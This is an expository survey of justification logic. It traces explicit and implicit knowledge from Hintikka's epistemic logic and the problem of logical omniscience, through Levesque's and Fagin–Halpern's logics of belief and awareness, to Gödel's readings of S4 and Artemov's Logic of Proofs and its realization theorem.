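# Explicit and implicit knowledge in justification logic: the principle t:F → □F

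## Implicit and explicit knowledge in epistemic logic, 1962 to 1991

Justification logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about what people know and about the reasons they have for it. Its characteristic formula, t:F, reads "t is a justification for F". Here F is a statement and t is the name of one particular reason, such as a proof or a photograph. Epistemic logic, an older field, has no names for reasons. Epistemic logicians write □F for "F is known", and they mean by it that F is true in every situation the knower cannot rule out. Some logics contain both kinds of formula, and their designers connect the two with the principle

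t:F → □F

Under the principle t:F → □F, if someone has a specific justification t for a statement F, then F is true in every situation compatible with what that person knows. Here t:F expresses explicit knowledge and □F expresses implicit knowledge. The converse is not derivable, because F can be true in every such situation even if the person has no justification for it at hand.

A pupil who has learned only the axioms of plane geometry knows implicitly that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, because this is true in every situation where the axioms hold. She can't explain why it is true, since she has never seen the proof. When she works through the proof, she gains a justification t for the theorem, which was already true in all the situations her knowledge left open and remains so.

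The distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge is older than the notation of justification logic. It grew out of a defect in the standard formal account of knowledge. Logicians who tried to repair that defect in the 1980s arrived at the same one-way implication, from explicit to implicit knowledge, but without the justification term t.

### Possible worlds and the logic S4

Well before 1962, philosophers had noticed that talk about knowledge follows laws. *Where's the Bridge? Epistemology and Epistemic Logic* (2012) names Rudolf Carnap, Jerzy Łoś, Arthur Prior, G. H. von Wright and Nicholas Rescher among them, and gives the obvious example that anyone who knows "p and q" also knows q. They could state such laws as axioms, but they had no suitable account of what makes a statement about knowledge true. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka supplied one in his book *Knowledge and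 Belief* (1962).

In the form that logicians now use, a model for knowledge starts from a set of possible worlds, each of them a complete way things might be. A valuation fixes which atomic statements are true at which worlds. An accessibility relation R links world w to world v when v is compatible with everything the agent knows in w. "Not", "and" and "if" behave at each world as they do in ordinary propositional logic, and knowledge gets a clause of its own:

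□F is true at w if and only if F is true at every world v such that wRv.

In *Epistemic Logic and Epistemology*, Johan van Benthem (2005) describes information in possible-worlds models as a range of open alternatives, which new information tends to shrink. Suppose a traveller wakes in a windowless room, having learned the night before from a reliable forecast that it will not snow. Two worlds remain accessible to her, one with rain and one without. She knows that it is not snowing, because it snows in neither world, but she does not know whether it is raining, because it rains in only one. When she looks outside, she rules out one of the two worlds and learns whether it is raining.

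S4 is one of the standard logics for reasoning about □. It consists of classical propositional logic, three axioms and a rule:

- Closure under implication: □(F → G) → (□F → □G). Someone who knows a conditional and also knows its "if" part knows its "then" part.
- Factivity: □F → F. Nobody knows a falsehood.
- Positive introspection: □F → □□F. Someone who knows F knows that she knows it.
- Necessitation: if F is a theorem, then so is □F. The agent knows all the laws of the logic, including the laws about her own knowledge.

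Necessitation applies to theorems only. It does not license the step from "it is raining" to "she knows that it is raining".

The first axiom and the rule hold in every possible-worlds model, but the other two axioms depend on the accessibility relation. Factivity holds if every world is accessible from itself, since F is then true at the actual world whenever it is true at all accessible ones. Positive introspection holds if accessibility is transitive. If an agent knows F at w, v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v, then transitivity makes u accessible from w, so F is true at u. This applies to every u accessible from v, so □F is true at v. It also applies to every v accessible from w, so □□F is true at w.

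Many authors go further and assume that accessibility is an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. This gives the stronger logic S5, which adds negative introspection, ¬□F → □¬□F. An agent who does not know F then always knows that she does not know it, whereas in S4 she may not know this. Van Benthem holds that the choice between these principles depends on what access agents have to their own range of alternatives, so the formal semantics does not settle it.

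### Logical omniscience

Closure and necessitation each look harmless. Together they produce an agent unlike any person. Suppose that G follows logically from F. Then:

1. F → G is a theorem.
2. □(F → G) is a theorem, by necessitation.
3. □(F → G) → (□F → □G) is an instance of closure.
4. □F → □G follows from lines 2 and 3.

So whoever knows F also knows G, however long the shortest derivation of G from F is. If G follows from two premises F₁ and F₂, the argument starts from the theorem F₁ → (F₂ → G) and applies closure twice. Each further premise takes one more application. Necessitation alone shows that the agent knows every tautology. If two statements are logically equivalent, an agent who knows one also knows the other. Hintikka noticed the problem himself and called it logical omniscience.

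Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may be given a six-hundred-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The two factors follow from what she knows, so in S4 she knows them too. But RSA encryption depends on her not knowing them in practice.

The derivation does not use factivity or introspection, so dropping them does not prevent omniscience. A logic of belief, which must omit factivity because people believe falsehoods, makes the believer omniscient in the same way. Changing the accessibility relation does not help either, because closure and necessitation hold for every such relation. If G is true wherever F is true, and F is true at all accessible worlds, then G is true at all of them too. Modeling an agent with ordinary limits requires changing the truth clause for □ or adding something to it.

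The alternative is to keep the clause and change what □ stands for. Hintikka considered reading his operator as "it follows from what the agent knows that F", though he did not favour it. On that reading, closure is no longer an exaggeration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) makes much the same distinction between what is knowable in principle, which is closed under consequence, and actual knowledge, no plausible version of which is. In *Implicit and Explicit Stances in Logic*, van Benthem (2016) writes that few people today still take the original epistemic logic as an analysis of the philosophical notion of knowledge, but he finds it a perfect fit for the semantic information an agent has. In this sense, □F expresses implicit knowledge. Since □ then no longer expresses actual knowledge, a computer scientist proposed a second operator for it in 1984.

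### Levesque's explicit and implicit belief

Hector Levesque worked on knowledge representation, the part of artificial intelligence that studies how to store information so that a program can draw conclusions from it. A knowledge base holds finitely many sentences, and what the system explicitly believes differs from what would be true of the world if those beliefs were true. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, gave each its own operator, with Bα for "the agent explicitly believes α" and Lα for "α is implicit in what the agent believes".

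Levesque replaced worlds with situations to separate the two. A possible world makes every atomic statement either true or false, whereas a situation can support the truth of an atomic statement p, its falsity, both, or neither. Partial situations correspond to the way people attend to some matters and leave others open. Support extends to complex sentences in the natural way. A situation supports the truth of ¬α if it supports the falsity of α, the truth of α ∧ β if it supports the truth of both parts, and the truth of α ∨ β if it supports the truth of at least one. The conditional α → β abbreviates ¬α ∨ β.

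Let S be the set of situations compatible with what the agent explicitly believes. The two operators then have these truth conditions:

- Bα is true if and only if every situation in S supports the truth of α.
- Lα is true if and only if α is true in every possible world that extends some situation in S.

A world extends a situation if it preserves every truth value the situation assigns and gives each atom exactly one truth value. Implicit belief is therefore Hintikka's notion, evaluated over complete worlds. Explicit belief is defined the same way, but with partial situations in place of worlds.

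These conditions make Bα → Lα valid. If Bα is true, every situation s in S supports the truth of α. A world that extends s fills in the atoms that s leaves open. This cannot undo the support for α, because support for "not", "and" and "or" depends only on what the situation already settles about their parts. So α is true at every world that extends a situation in S, which means that Lα is true.

The converse fails. Let S contain a single situation that supports neither p nor ¬p. That situation does not support p ∨ ¬p, so B(p ∨ ¬p) is false. Every complete world makes p ∨ ¬p true, so L(p ∨ ¬p) is true. The agent therefore no longer explicitly believes every tautology.

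Closure under implication also fails for B, but the reason is less comfortable because it relies on a contradictory situation. Let S contain two situations. One is an ordinary world in which p and q are both true. The other supports both the truth and the falsity of p, and supports neither the truth nor the falsity of q. Both situations support p. Both also support p → q, the first because it supports q and the second because it supports ¬p. So the agent explicitly believes p and p → q, but she does not explicitly believe q, because the second situation does not support it. She does believe q implicitly, since no complete world can extend the contradictory situation, and q is true in the ordinary world, the only one left to consider.

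The counterexample to closure under modus ponens needs a contradictory situation. In Levesque's logic, (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → B(q ∨ (p ∧ ¬p)) is valid, because a situation that supports both p and ¬p ∨ q must support either q or a contradiction. So an agent who believes p and p → q but not q must consider some contradictory situation possible. This describes the pupil with her axioms poorly, because she has only failed to see what follows from them, and nothing about her suggests that she takes a contradiction to be possible.

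Levesque's agent also remains a perfect reasoner in a weaker logic. If she explicitly believes p ∧ q, she explicitly believes p. If she explicitly believes p, she explicitly believes p ∨ q for every q, including statements about things she has never heard of. The weaker logic allows faster reasoning. When the knowledge base and the query are both conjunctions of disjunctions of atoms and negated atoms, a program can decide in time proportional to the product of their lengths whether explicit belief in the first implies explicit belief in the second. The corresponding problem for implicit belief is as hard as deciding entailment in propositional logic.

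### Awareness as a filter

Levesque's language had one agent and no beliefs about beliefs. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern removed both restrictions and proposed two further logics. One models an agent as a "society of minds" whose separate clusters of belief may contradict one another. The other is based on the idea that a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it, a condition that the step from p to p ∨ q ignores. In the 1988 journal version, Fagin and Halpern stressed that logical omniscience has several sources, so we should not expect a single remedy.

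Their logic of general awareness keeps Hintikka's worlds and leaves the clause for □ alone. It adds, for each agent and each world, a set of formulas of which the agent is aware there. This awareness set can contain any formulas at all. With A for awareness and E for the explicit attitude, the definition is

Eφ ↔ □φ ∧ Aφ

Explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. If accessibility is reflexive, □ is factive and the same definition gives explicit knowledge. Since Eφ is the conjunction of □φ and awareness of φ, Eφ → □φ holds by propositional logic alone. The converse fails whenever the agent implicitly knows something she is unaware of. For the same reason, the agent need not be omniscient, since she does not explicitly know tautologies or consequences outside her awareness set. An agent aware of every formula would still be omniscient.

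The freedom to choose any awareness set has odd results. Take a model with a single world, accessible from itself, at which A and B are both true (these are now two atomic statements). Let the agent's awareness set contain the formula A ∧ B and nothing else. Then:

- □(A ∧ B) is true, and so are □A and □B.
- The agent is aware of A ∧ B, so she explicitly knows A ∧ B.
- She is not aware of A, so she does not explicitly know A.

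An agent can explicitly know A ∧ B without explicitly knowing A, so the inference from knowing a conjunction to knowing its conjuncts, which seemed too obvious to need defending in early epistemic logic, fails for explicit knowledge. Similarly, one can construct an agent who explicitly knows A ∧ A without explicitly knowing A.

There is some reason to tolerate this, because Fagin and Halpern also allowed awareness to stand for what an agent can compute within a time limit, and a program can store the string "A ∧ B" before it has derived A from it. But the model doesn't represent the derivation. It doesn't distinguish an agent who is one easy step away from A from an agent who is a thousand steps away from a deep theorem, because in both cases a formula is just missing from the agent's awareness set.

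The other response is to put conditions on the set. If an agent who is aware of a formula is always aware of its parts, then an agent who explicitly knows A ∧ B also explicitly knows A. A common and stronger condition makes awareness depend on vocabulary alone, so that the agent is aware of exactly those formulas whose atomic statements she is aware of. This fits the idea of having a concept, but it brings back much of the omniscience, because an agent who explicitly knows F then explicitly knows every logical consequence of F that she has the vocabulary to state. The pupil understands "triangle", "angle" and "180 degrees", so she is aware of the theorem about the angles of a triangle. She also implicitly knows the theorem, so by the 1988 definition she knows it explicitly, even if she has no proof of it.

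In more recent work on the definition, Lorini and Song (2022) compute awareness from the agent's belief base, the sentences the agent holds, instead of letting the modeller choose it freely. They show that the resulting logic can be translated into the logic of general awareness. Awareness in their logic is therefore based on what the agent believes, but not on her reasons for believing it.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, attack the definition itself. They work with awareness in the vocabulary sense. Their first illustration is a woman who knows the colour of her smartphone but is not thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. Their objection concerns a formula that is valid under the 1988 definition:

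□φ ∧ □(φ → ψ) → (Aψ → Eψ)

If an agent implicitly knows φ and implicitly knows that φ implies ψ, then she explicitly knows ψ whenever she is aware of ψ, even if she is not aware of φ.

They illustrate the problem with two students in a geometry exam who have to say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. The proof uses three facts: the ratio of the sides in a 30-60-90 triangle, the theorem that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, and the equality of the angles opposite equal sides. Both students have learned all three and implicitly know that each step of the proof is correct. Student a has all three facts in mind. Student b is not aware of the exterior-angle theorem, so she never reaches the intermediate result she needs, that two of the angles in the figure add up to 60 degrees. She is aware of the statement "x is 30 degrees" because it is printed on the exam paper.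 Under the 1988 definition, she therefore explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, even though she cannot answer the question.

Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to let unawareness limit which worlds the agent can tell apart. They use two relations. The first is the usual accessibility relation, which they take to be an equivalence. The second links any two worlds that agree on every atomic statement the agent is aware of, provided that she is aware of the same statements in both. An agent explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and φ is true at every world she can reach by any chain of steps along the two relations.

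Modelling the exam this way takes three worlds. In the actual world w, the intermediate result and the answer are both true. In v, the intermediate result is false but x is still 30 degrees. In u, both are false. Ordinary accessibility connects v with u and leaves w by itself, so at w both students implicitly know the answer. Student b is unaware of the intermediate result, so w and v look the same to her. She can pass from w to v and then to u, where x is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer. Student a is aware of the intermediate result, so she cannot pass from w to v, and she explicitly knows the answer.

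Explicit knowledge in this logic still implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer add up to explicit knowledge. The introspection principles fare as follows:

| Principle for explicit knowledge | Formula | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Eφ → φ | yes |
| Positive introspection | Eφ → EEφ | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Eφ → E¬Eφ | no |
| Weak negative introspection | ¬Eφ ∧ Aφ → E¬Eφ | yes |

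Negative introspection fails for explicit knowledge because someone who is unaware of φ is also unaware of the statement that she does not know φ. The principle holds if awareness of φ is added to the premise. Implicit knowledge in the same models satisfies full negative introspection, as in S5. An agent cannot explicitly know A ∧ B without explicitly knowing A, since awareness of a conjunction here means awareness of the atoms in it.

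The new definition handles student b well but does not help with the pupil who has the axioms. In this logic too, an agent who explicitly knows φ also explicitly knows any ψ that follows logically from φ, provided she is aware of ψ. Kubono and Tojo themselves set aside the case of a chess player who knows all the rules but does not see an available checkmate, because that failure comes from the size of the search and not from a missing concept. The pupil's failure is of the same kind. She lacks a proof, and nothing in these models represents a proof.

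### Every situation, or some reason

Wansing, in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief*, shows that every model of Levesque's logic, and every model of Fagin and Halpern's logics of awareness and of local reasoning, yields a model with "non-normal" worlds, where the usual laws of logic may fail, in which exactly the same formulas of the language are valid. Partial situations and awareness sets can therefore be seen as two ways of adding points at which a logical truth can be false. In both, the agent's explicit attitude depends on what is true across a range of cases, sometimes with a further restriction, and not on what she could say if asked how she knows.

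People usually defend a claim to knowledge by giving a reason, and seldom by surveying cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person claims to know that Abraham Lincoln was tall. If challenged, she will mention the books she has read and the photographs of Lincoln standing next to other people. She will hardly reply that Lincoln is tall in all situations compatible with her knowledge.

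"Implicit knowledge" can be read with a universal or an existential quantifier. On the universal reading, an agent implicitly knows F if F is true in all the situations she cannot rule out. On the existential reading, she implicitly knows F if there is some reason for F that nobody has yet named. Hintikka, Levesque, and Fagin and Halpern all use the universal reading, which is also the reading of □ in t:F → □F.

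Logicians are used to seeing the two readings agree. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, proved in 1929, shows that a formula of first-order logic is true under all interpretations exactly when it has a proof. If the pupil's axioms are set out in first-order logic, completeness also guarantees a proof of her theorem from them, because the theorem is true in every structure that satisfies them. But the mere existence of a proof doesn't help her in the exam. Van Benthem makes a related point about Plato's definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The definition requires justification in addition to belief, and this requirement would be unnecessary if justification were guaranteed whenever the universal condition held.

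The choice of reading also determines how much t:F → □F claims. If □F meant only "F has some justification", the principle would be trivial, since it would lead from a particular reason to the existence of a reason. The converse, that □F guarantees some t with t:F, would also hold by definition. On the universal reading, a justification for F has to be good enough that F is true in every situation the agent considers open. A proof from known axioms meets that requirement, but a newspaper report might not. The converse also no longer holds by definition, and it becomes a serious question whether everything true in all open situations has a reason that someone could in principle produce.

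Van Benthem asked for a logic with room for both quantifiers in "Reflections on Epistemic Logic", published in the 1991 volume of *Logique et Analyse*, though he later dated it 1993. In 2005 he described the proposal as a merger of epistemic logic with a "calculus of evidence", which he said epistemic logic needed to serve epistemology properly. Artemov and Nogina (2005), in *From Logic of Proofs to Evidence-Based Logics of Knowledge*, also date the discussion of such a logic to the early 1990s, and say it should contain both the usual statement that agent i knows F and statements of the form t:F.

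Mathematical proof was the obvious place to look for such a calculus, because proofs already obey laws much like those of S4. A proof of F → G and a proof of F can be combined, with one added inference, into a proof of G. Checking a proof of F yields a proof that it proves F. These laws are closure and positive introspection with the reasons made explicit.

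## The Logic of Proofs and its operations, 1933 to 2001

Kurt Gödel had noticed the resemblance between S4 and mathematical proof as early as 1933, although he was not studying knowledge at the time. He wanted to explain intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, in terms that a classical mathematician could accept. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, held that a mathematical statement is true only if we have a proof of it. Between 1931 and 1934 Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov worked out what this means for compound statements:

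- To prove A ∧ B, one has to prove both A and B.
- To prove A ∨ B, one has to pick one of the two and prove it.
- To prove A → B, one needs a construction that yields a proof of B whenever it receives a proof of A.
- Nothing proves a contradiction. To prove ¬A, one needs a construction that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction.

Logicians call this the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov (BHK) interpretation. It leaves "proof" and "construction" undefined. The explanation is circular if the proofs are intuitionistic, so Kolmogorov used proofs from ordinary classical mathematics. Gödel set out to make Kolmogorov's version precise.

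### Gödel's two readings of S4

In his 1933 paper, Gödel read □F as "F is provable" and proposed the axioms of S4 as the laws of provability. He translated intuitionistic formulas into this language by putting □ before each subformula, and showed that S4 proves the translation of every intuitionistic theorem. He conjectured that S4 does not prove the translation of any other formula, and J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski later proved this. For example, the law of excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, translates to □(□p ∨ □¬□p), which means that either p is provable or it is provable that p is not provable. This is another form of negative introspection. S4 does not prove it, just as intuitionists reject excluded middle. Artemov (1998), in *Explicit Provability*, gives priority for much of this to Orlov, who published the same modal axioms and the same way of prefixing subformulas in 1928, over a weaker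 propositional logic. Gödel apparently did not know of Orlov's paper.

The translation explains intuitionistic logic only if "provable" in S4 has a definite meaning. Gödel saw that it cannot mean provable in a fixed formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

1. □⊥ → ⊥ is an instance of factivity. If □ means "provable in PA", it says that no contradiction is provable in PA, so that PA is consistent.
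2. □(□⊥ → ⊥) is a theorem of S4, by necessitation. It says that the consistency of PA is provable in PA.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the consistency of PA is not provable in PA, unless PA is inconsistent.

PA cannot in general prove "if F is provable, then F". This is because PA has nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, the "number" that encodes a proof of F can be one of the extra elements. Then "there is a proof of F" is true in the model, even though no one could ever write the proof down, and F itself may be false there.

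In a lecture in Vienna in 1938, Gödel suggested replacing "F is provable" by "t is a proof of F", where t names a particular proof. This removes the difficulty, because one can check mechanically whether a given number t encodes a proof of F, and the check can be carried out in PA. If t does encode a proof of F, then PA proves F, and therefore t:F → F. If it does not, then PA proves ¬t:F, which also implies t:F → F. PA therefore proves factivity for each particular t, even though it does not prove factivity for "F is provable".

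Gödel's lecture remained unpublished until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had independently found the logic of explicit proofs, which he called the Logic of Proofs, or LP. He presented it at conferences in Münster and Amsterdam in 1994, then described it in a technical report in 1995 and a journal article in 2001. Gödel's sketch had counterparts of two of LP's three operations but gave no exact definitions, and it left open whether explicit proofs could account for all of S4. Provability in PA obeys a different modal logic, GL, which Robert Solovay proved complete in 1976. Artemov's *Gödel and two models of provability* treats GL and LP as answers to two separate problems that Gödel left.

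### Terms, axioms and constants

LP adds a new category of expressions, justification terms, to classical propositional logic. Their grammar is

t ::= x | c | t·t | t + t | !t

A variable x stands for an unspecified proof, and a constant c for a proof of an axiom. If t is a term and F is a formula, then t:F is a formula too, so one statement about proofs can occur inside another, as in s:(t:F). The axioms are those of classical propositional logic together with the following:

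- Application: s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)
- Sum: s:F → (s + t):F and t:F → (s + t):F
- Proof checker: t:F → !t:(t:F)
- Factivity: t:F → F

The two rules are modus ponens and a rule that introduces c:A for any axiom A and any constant c.

Application records a single step of modus ponens. Suppose s is a proof that if two lines are parallel, then certain angles are equal, and t is a proof that the lines are parallel. Then s·t is the proof that combines them to show that the angles are equal. S4 puts the same □ in front of the premises and the conclusion, but in LP the conclusion has its own term, longer than the term for either premise. So no single "t:" behaves like □, and the formula t:(F → G) → (t:F → t:G) is not a theorem, because a proof of the two premises need not contain the inference from them.

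The sum s + t keeps the proofs s and t together without drawing a conclusion from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains enough evidence for F, so does the two-volume set. A sum can justify several statements at once: if s:F and t:G, then s + t justifies both F and G. Ordinary written proofs fit this if we count every line of a proof, not just the last, as something it proves. Sum also implies that adding evidence never destroys a justification. This is safe for mathematical proofs but a substantial assumption about testimony, where a second witness may discredit the first.

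The proof checker ! turns a proof t of F into a certificate !t that t proves F. If t is the argument in a submitted paper and F is its theorem, then !t is the referee's report confirming the proof. The output of a proof-verification program is another example. The report supports t:F, which is a statement about the paper rather than about mathematics. An editor who then checks the report produces !!t, a justification of !t:(t:F). In S4, positive introspection takes □F to □□F, but the notation does not show that the outer □ requires a new piece of evidence.

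Constants are where analysis stops. A formula such as c:(A ∧ B → A) records that the agent accepts an axiom outright, with c as the name of the reason. A constant specification lists the axioms accepted in this way and the constants that justify them. Its choice determines how much logic the agent accepts:

- If the list is empty, the agent is a complete sceptic, for whom no formula is provably justified. She can still reason conditionally, from x:(F → G) and y:F to (x·y):G.
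- A finite list is enough for any one derivation, since a derivation introduces only finitely many constants.
- An axiomatically appropriate list supplies a constant for every axiom.
- The total list lets every constant justify every axiom.

Under the necessitation rule of S4, an agent knows all theorems at once. The corresponding rule in LP covers only axioms, so the justification of any other theorem must be built from constants using the operations.

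Explicit justifications also distinguish between equivalent statements. Fermat's Last Theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable, and so equivalent in that sense, but a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In LP, X ↔ Y may be a theorem even though t:X and t:Y differ in truth value. Justifications of X and Y are still connected, because if u justifies X → Y and v justifies X, then u·v justifies Y.

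Logicians later obtained other justification logics by dropping or adding axioms. In the table, each logic has constants for all its axioms.

| Justification logic | Axioms for terms | Modal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| J | application and sum | K (closure and necessitation only) |
| JT | those of J, and t:F → F | T (K with factivity) |
| J4 | those of J, and t:F → !t:(t:F) | K4 (K with positive introspection) |
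| LP | those of J, t:F → F and t:F → !t:(t:F) | S4 |
| JT45 | those of LP, and ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F) | S5 |

J and J4 lack factivity, so they suit belief. JT45 has a fourth operation, ?, which Eric Pacuit and Natalia Rubtsova introduced independently in 2006. When t does not justify F, ?t is meant to justify the statement that t does not justify F. Mathematical proofs have no such operation. A proof establishes finitely many statements and fails to establish infinitely many others, so ?t would have to be a single proof of infinitely many statements. A real proof checker avoids this problem because its user supplies both t and F. JT45 therefore took justification logic beyond mathematical proofs, its original subject. An infinite family of modal logics now have justification counterparts, most of them with little connection to arithmetic.

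### Internalization

LP can represent its own derivations. If F is a theorem, then for some term p without variables, p:F is also a theorem. The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation of F and has three cases.

- If F is an axiom, the constant rule gives c:F, so let p be c.
- If F is a formula c:A that the constant rule introduced, the proof-checker axiom gives !c:(c:A), so let p be !c.
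- If F follows by modus ponens from G → F and G, both of these have shorter derivations. By the induction hypothesis there are terms u and v such that u:(G → F) and v:G are theorems. Application gives (u·v):F, so let p be u·v.

The term p is a blueprint of the derivation, with a constant for each axiom and a dot for each use of modus ponens. Fitting (2005), in *Logics with Explicit Evidence*, works through a small case. Let c justify the axiom P ∧ Q → P. An instance of application is

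c:(P ∧ Q → P) → (x:(P ∧ Q) → (c·x):P)

and modus ponens yields x:(P ∧ Q) → (c·x):P. To internalize this derivation, let !c justify the formula c:(P ∧ Q → P) and let a new constant d justify the instance of application. The result is (d·!c):(x:(P ∧ Q) → (c·x):P).

The argument also works with assumptions, and the result is called the lifting lemma. If F is derivable from assumptions G₁, …, Gₙ, then there is a term t(y₁, …, yₙ) such that t(y₁, …, yₙ):F is derivable from y₁:G₁, …, yₙ:Gₙ. An assumption that already has the form s:G needs no new variable, since !s justifies it. The term t can be constructed from the derivation of F, and it combines reasons for the assumptions into a reason for F.

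Internalization brings back a form of logical omniscience, because every theorem of LP has a justification. But the justification term p grows with the derivation, while □F is equally short for an easy theorem and a hard one. Fitting proposes bounding what an agent knows by the complexity of its reasons. LP itself sets no such bound, and the length of a reason is only part of the difficulty. For example, a single multiplication proves the factorization of a six-hundred-digit number, but this short proof is very hard to find.

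### Realization: finding the terms behind □

The forgetful projection replaces every "t:" in a formula with □, which turns each theorem of LP into a theorem of S4. The application axiom becomes closure under modus ponens, the proof-checker axiom becomes positive introspection, and factivity becomes factivity for □. The sum axiom becomes the trivial □F → □F, and the constant rule becomes necessitation for axioms.

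In the other direction one has to find terms that the modal formula does not mention. Artemov's realization theorem states that this is always possible. For every theorem of S4, one can replace each occurrence of □ by a term so that the result is a theorem of LP. If LP° is the set of forgetful projections of theorems of LP, the two directions together give

LP° = S4

Take the theorem □p ∨ □q → □(p ∨ q). Let a justify the axiom p → p ∨ q, and let b justify q → p ∨ q.

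1. a:(p → p ∨ q) and b:(q → p ∨ q), by the constant rule.
2. x:p → (a·x):(p ∨ q) and y:q → (b·y):(p ∨ q), by application.
3. (a·x):(p ∨ q) → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q) and (b·y):(p ∨ q) → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q), by sum.
4. x:p ∨ y:q → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q), from lines 2 and 3 by propositional logic.

Suppose someone has two documents x and y, and knows that either x proves p or y proves q, but not which. She can still justify p ∨ q with the sum a·x + b·y, which works in both cases. Neither a·x nor b·y is enough alone, because x may not prove p and y may not prove q.

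This is the operation missing from Gödel's 1938 sketch, and Artemov shows that explicit proofs need it to account for all of S4. Fitting found a way around it, at a price. Without +, a theorem of S4 corresponds to a disjunction of several explicit formulas. In the example the disjunction is

(x:p ∨ y:q → (a·x):(p ∨ q)) ∨ (x:p ∨ y:q → (b·y):(p ∨ q))

This is a theorem even without the sum axioms, because the first half is true if x proves p and the second half is true if y proves q. However, it does not provide a single justification that works in both cases.

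The proof checker becomes necessary when one □ stands inside another. The formula □p ∨ □q → □(□p ∨ □q) has the realization

x:p ∨ y:q → (a·!x + b·!y):(x:p ∨ y:q)

where a and b now justify the axioms x:p → x:p ∨ y:q and y:q → x:p ∨ y:q. To apply a, one needs a justification of x:p, and !x provides it.

In all these examples, the boxes in the "if" part became variables, and the box in the "then" part became a term built from them. Artemov's theorem guarantees a realization of this kind, which he calls normal. An occurrence of □ is negative if it lies in the "if" part of an odd number of conditionals, counting ¬F as F → ⊥, and positive otherwise. A normal realization replaces the negative occurrences with variables. Under this reading, □F → □G means that there is a method for turning any proof x of F into a proof t(x) of G, which is close to what Heyting and Kolmogorov meant by a proof of an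 implication.

The proof of the theorem is an algorithm. It starts from a derivation in a sequent calculus, a system whose lines say that some conclusion follows from a list of assumptions. The derivation must not use the cut rule, which permits a lemma to appear in the middle of a derivation and vanish from the end. A vanished lemma serves as a conclusion in one place and as an assumption in another, so its boxes would need to be terms and variables at once. Given a derivation without cuts, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

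1. It replaces the negative boxes by variables, using the same variable wherever the same box recurs in the derivation.
2. For a positive box that the derivation introduces in n different places, it writes a sum u₁ + … + uₙ of placeholders.
3. It works from the axioms towards the final line. Wherever the derivation introduces □, everything above that point is already a derivation in LP, and the lifting lemma turns it into a term. This term replaces the placeholder for that place.

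The derivation of □p ∨ □q → □(p ∨ q) splits into a branch for p and a branch for q. Each branch introduces the box on the right once, which produces the two summands. The algorithm often produces longer terms than necessary. For example, it might produce a·(d·!x) instead of a·x, where d is a constant for the axiom x:p → p. One modal theorem can therefore have many realizations.

Artemov completed Gödel's project by connecting LP to arithmetic. Each term becomes a number, the operations become computable functions on numbers that encode proofs, and t:F becomes the arithmetical statement that t's number encodes a proof of F. A formula is a theorem of LP with a given constant specification exactly when PA proves all its translations that respect the specification. Intuitionistic logic can thus be interpreted in S4, S4 in LP, and LP in classical proofs. Artemov's *Operations on proofs that can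 be specified by means of modal logic* (2001) gives a reason to think that the list of operations is complete, since ·, + and ! are enough to express any operation on proofs that a propositional modal formula can specify and that does not depend on the choice of proof system.

The realization theorem partly answers whether everything true in all open situations has a reason that someone could produce. The answer is yes for the laws of S4, since every law about □ is also a law about reasons, but the theorem does not extend this to particular facts. For example, let p be "it is not snowing", which the traveller knows implicitly. Then □p is true of her, but it is not a theorem of S4, so the realization theorem does not provide a t such that t:p. It provides only conditional results, such as x:p → (a·x):(p ∨ q) from the law □p → □(p ∨ q). This gives her a reason for p ∨ q once she has a reason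 x for p, which must come from outside logic.

The same limit applies to the pupil who has the axioms of geometry but no proof about the angles of a triangle. LP has no quantifiers, so it cannot express her theorem properly, but the same reasoning applies. If she has reasons for the axioms and the theorem follows from them, then some combination of those reasons justifies the theorem, though she may never construct it. Expressing that she has implicit knowledge without having constructed a justification requires a language with both □ and t:, and realization in such a language is a much harder problem.

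### Constants that justify statements about themselves

The constant rule of LP allows c to justify an axiom in which c itself occurs. This self-reference comes up naturally in realizations, for example that of the S4 theorem ¬□(p ∧ ¬□p), which means that nobody can know both that p is true and that they do not know it. The theorem is a counterpart, for knowledge, of G. E. Moore's observation that it is strange to assert "p, but I don't believe that p".

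To realize this theorem, replace the outer □ by a variable x and look for a term t that makes ¬x:(p ∧ ¬t:p) provable. Suppose that x:(p ∧ ¬t:p). A constant c justifies the axiom (p ∧ ¬t:p) → p, so application gives (c·x):p. Factivity applied to the assumption gives ¬t:p. These two results contradict each other if t is the term c·x. The realization is therefore

¬x:(p ∧ ¬(c·x):p)

The constant c in this formula justifies the axiom (p ∧ ¬(c·x):p) → p, which mentions c.

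Roman Kuznets proved, in a 2006 paper with Vladimir Brezhnev, that some theorems of S4 have no realization in LP without self-referential constants, however the terms are chosen. The same holds for T and K4, but K can be realized without them.

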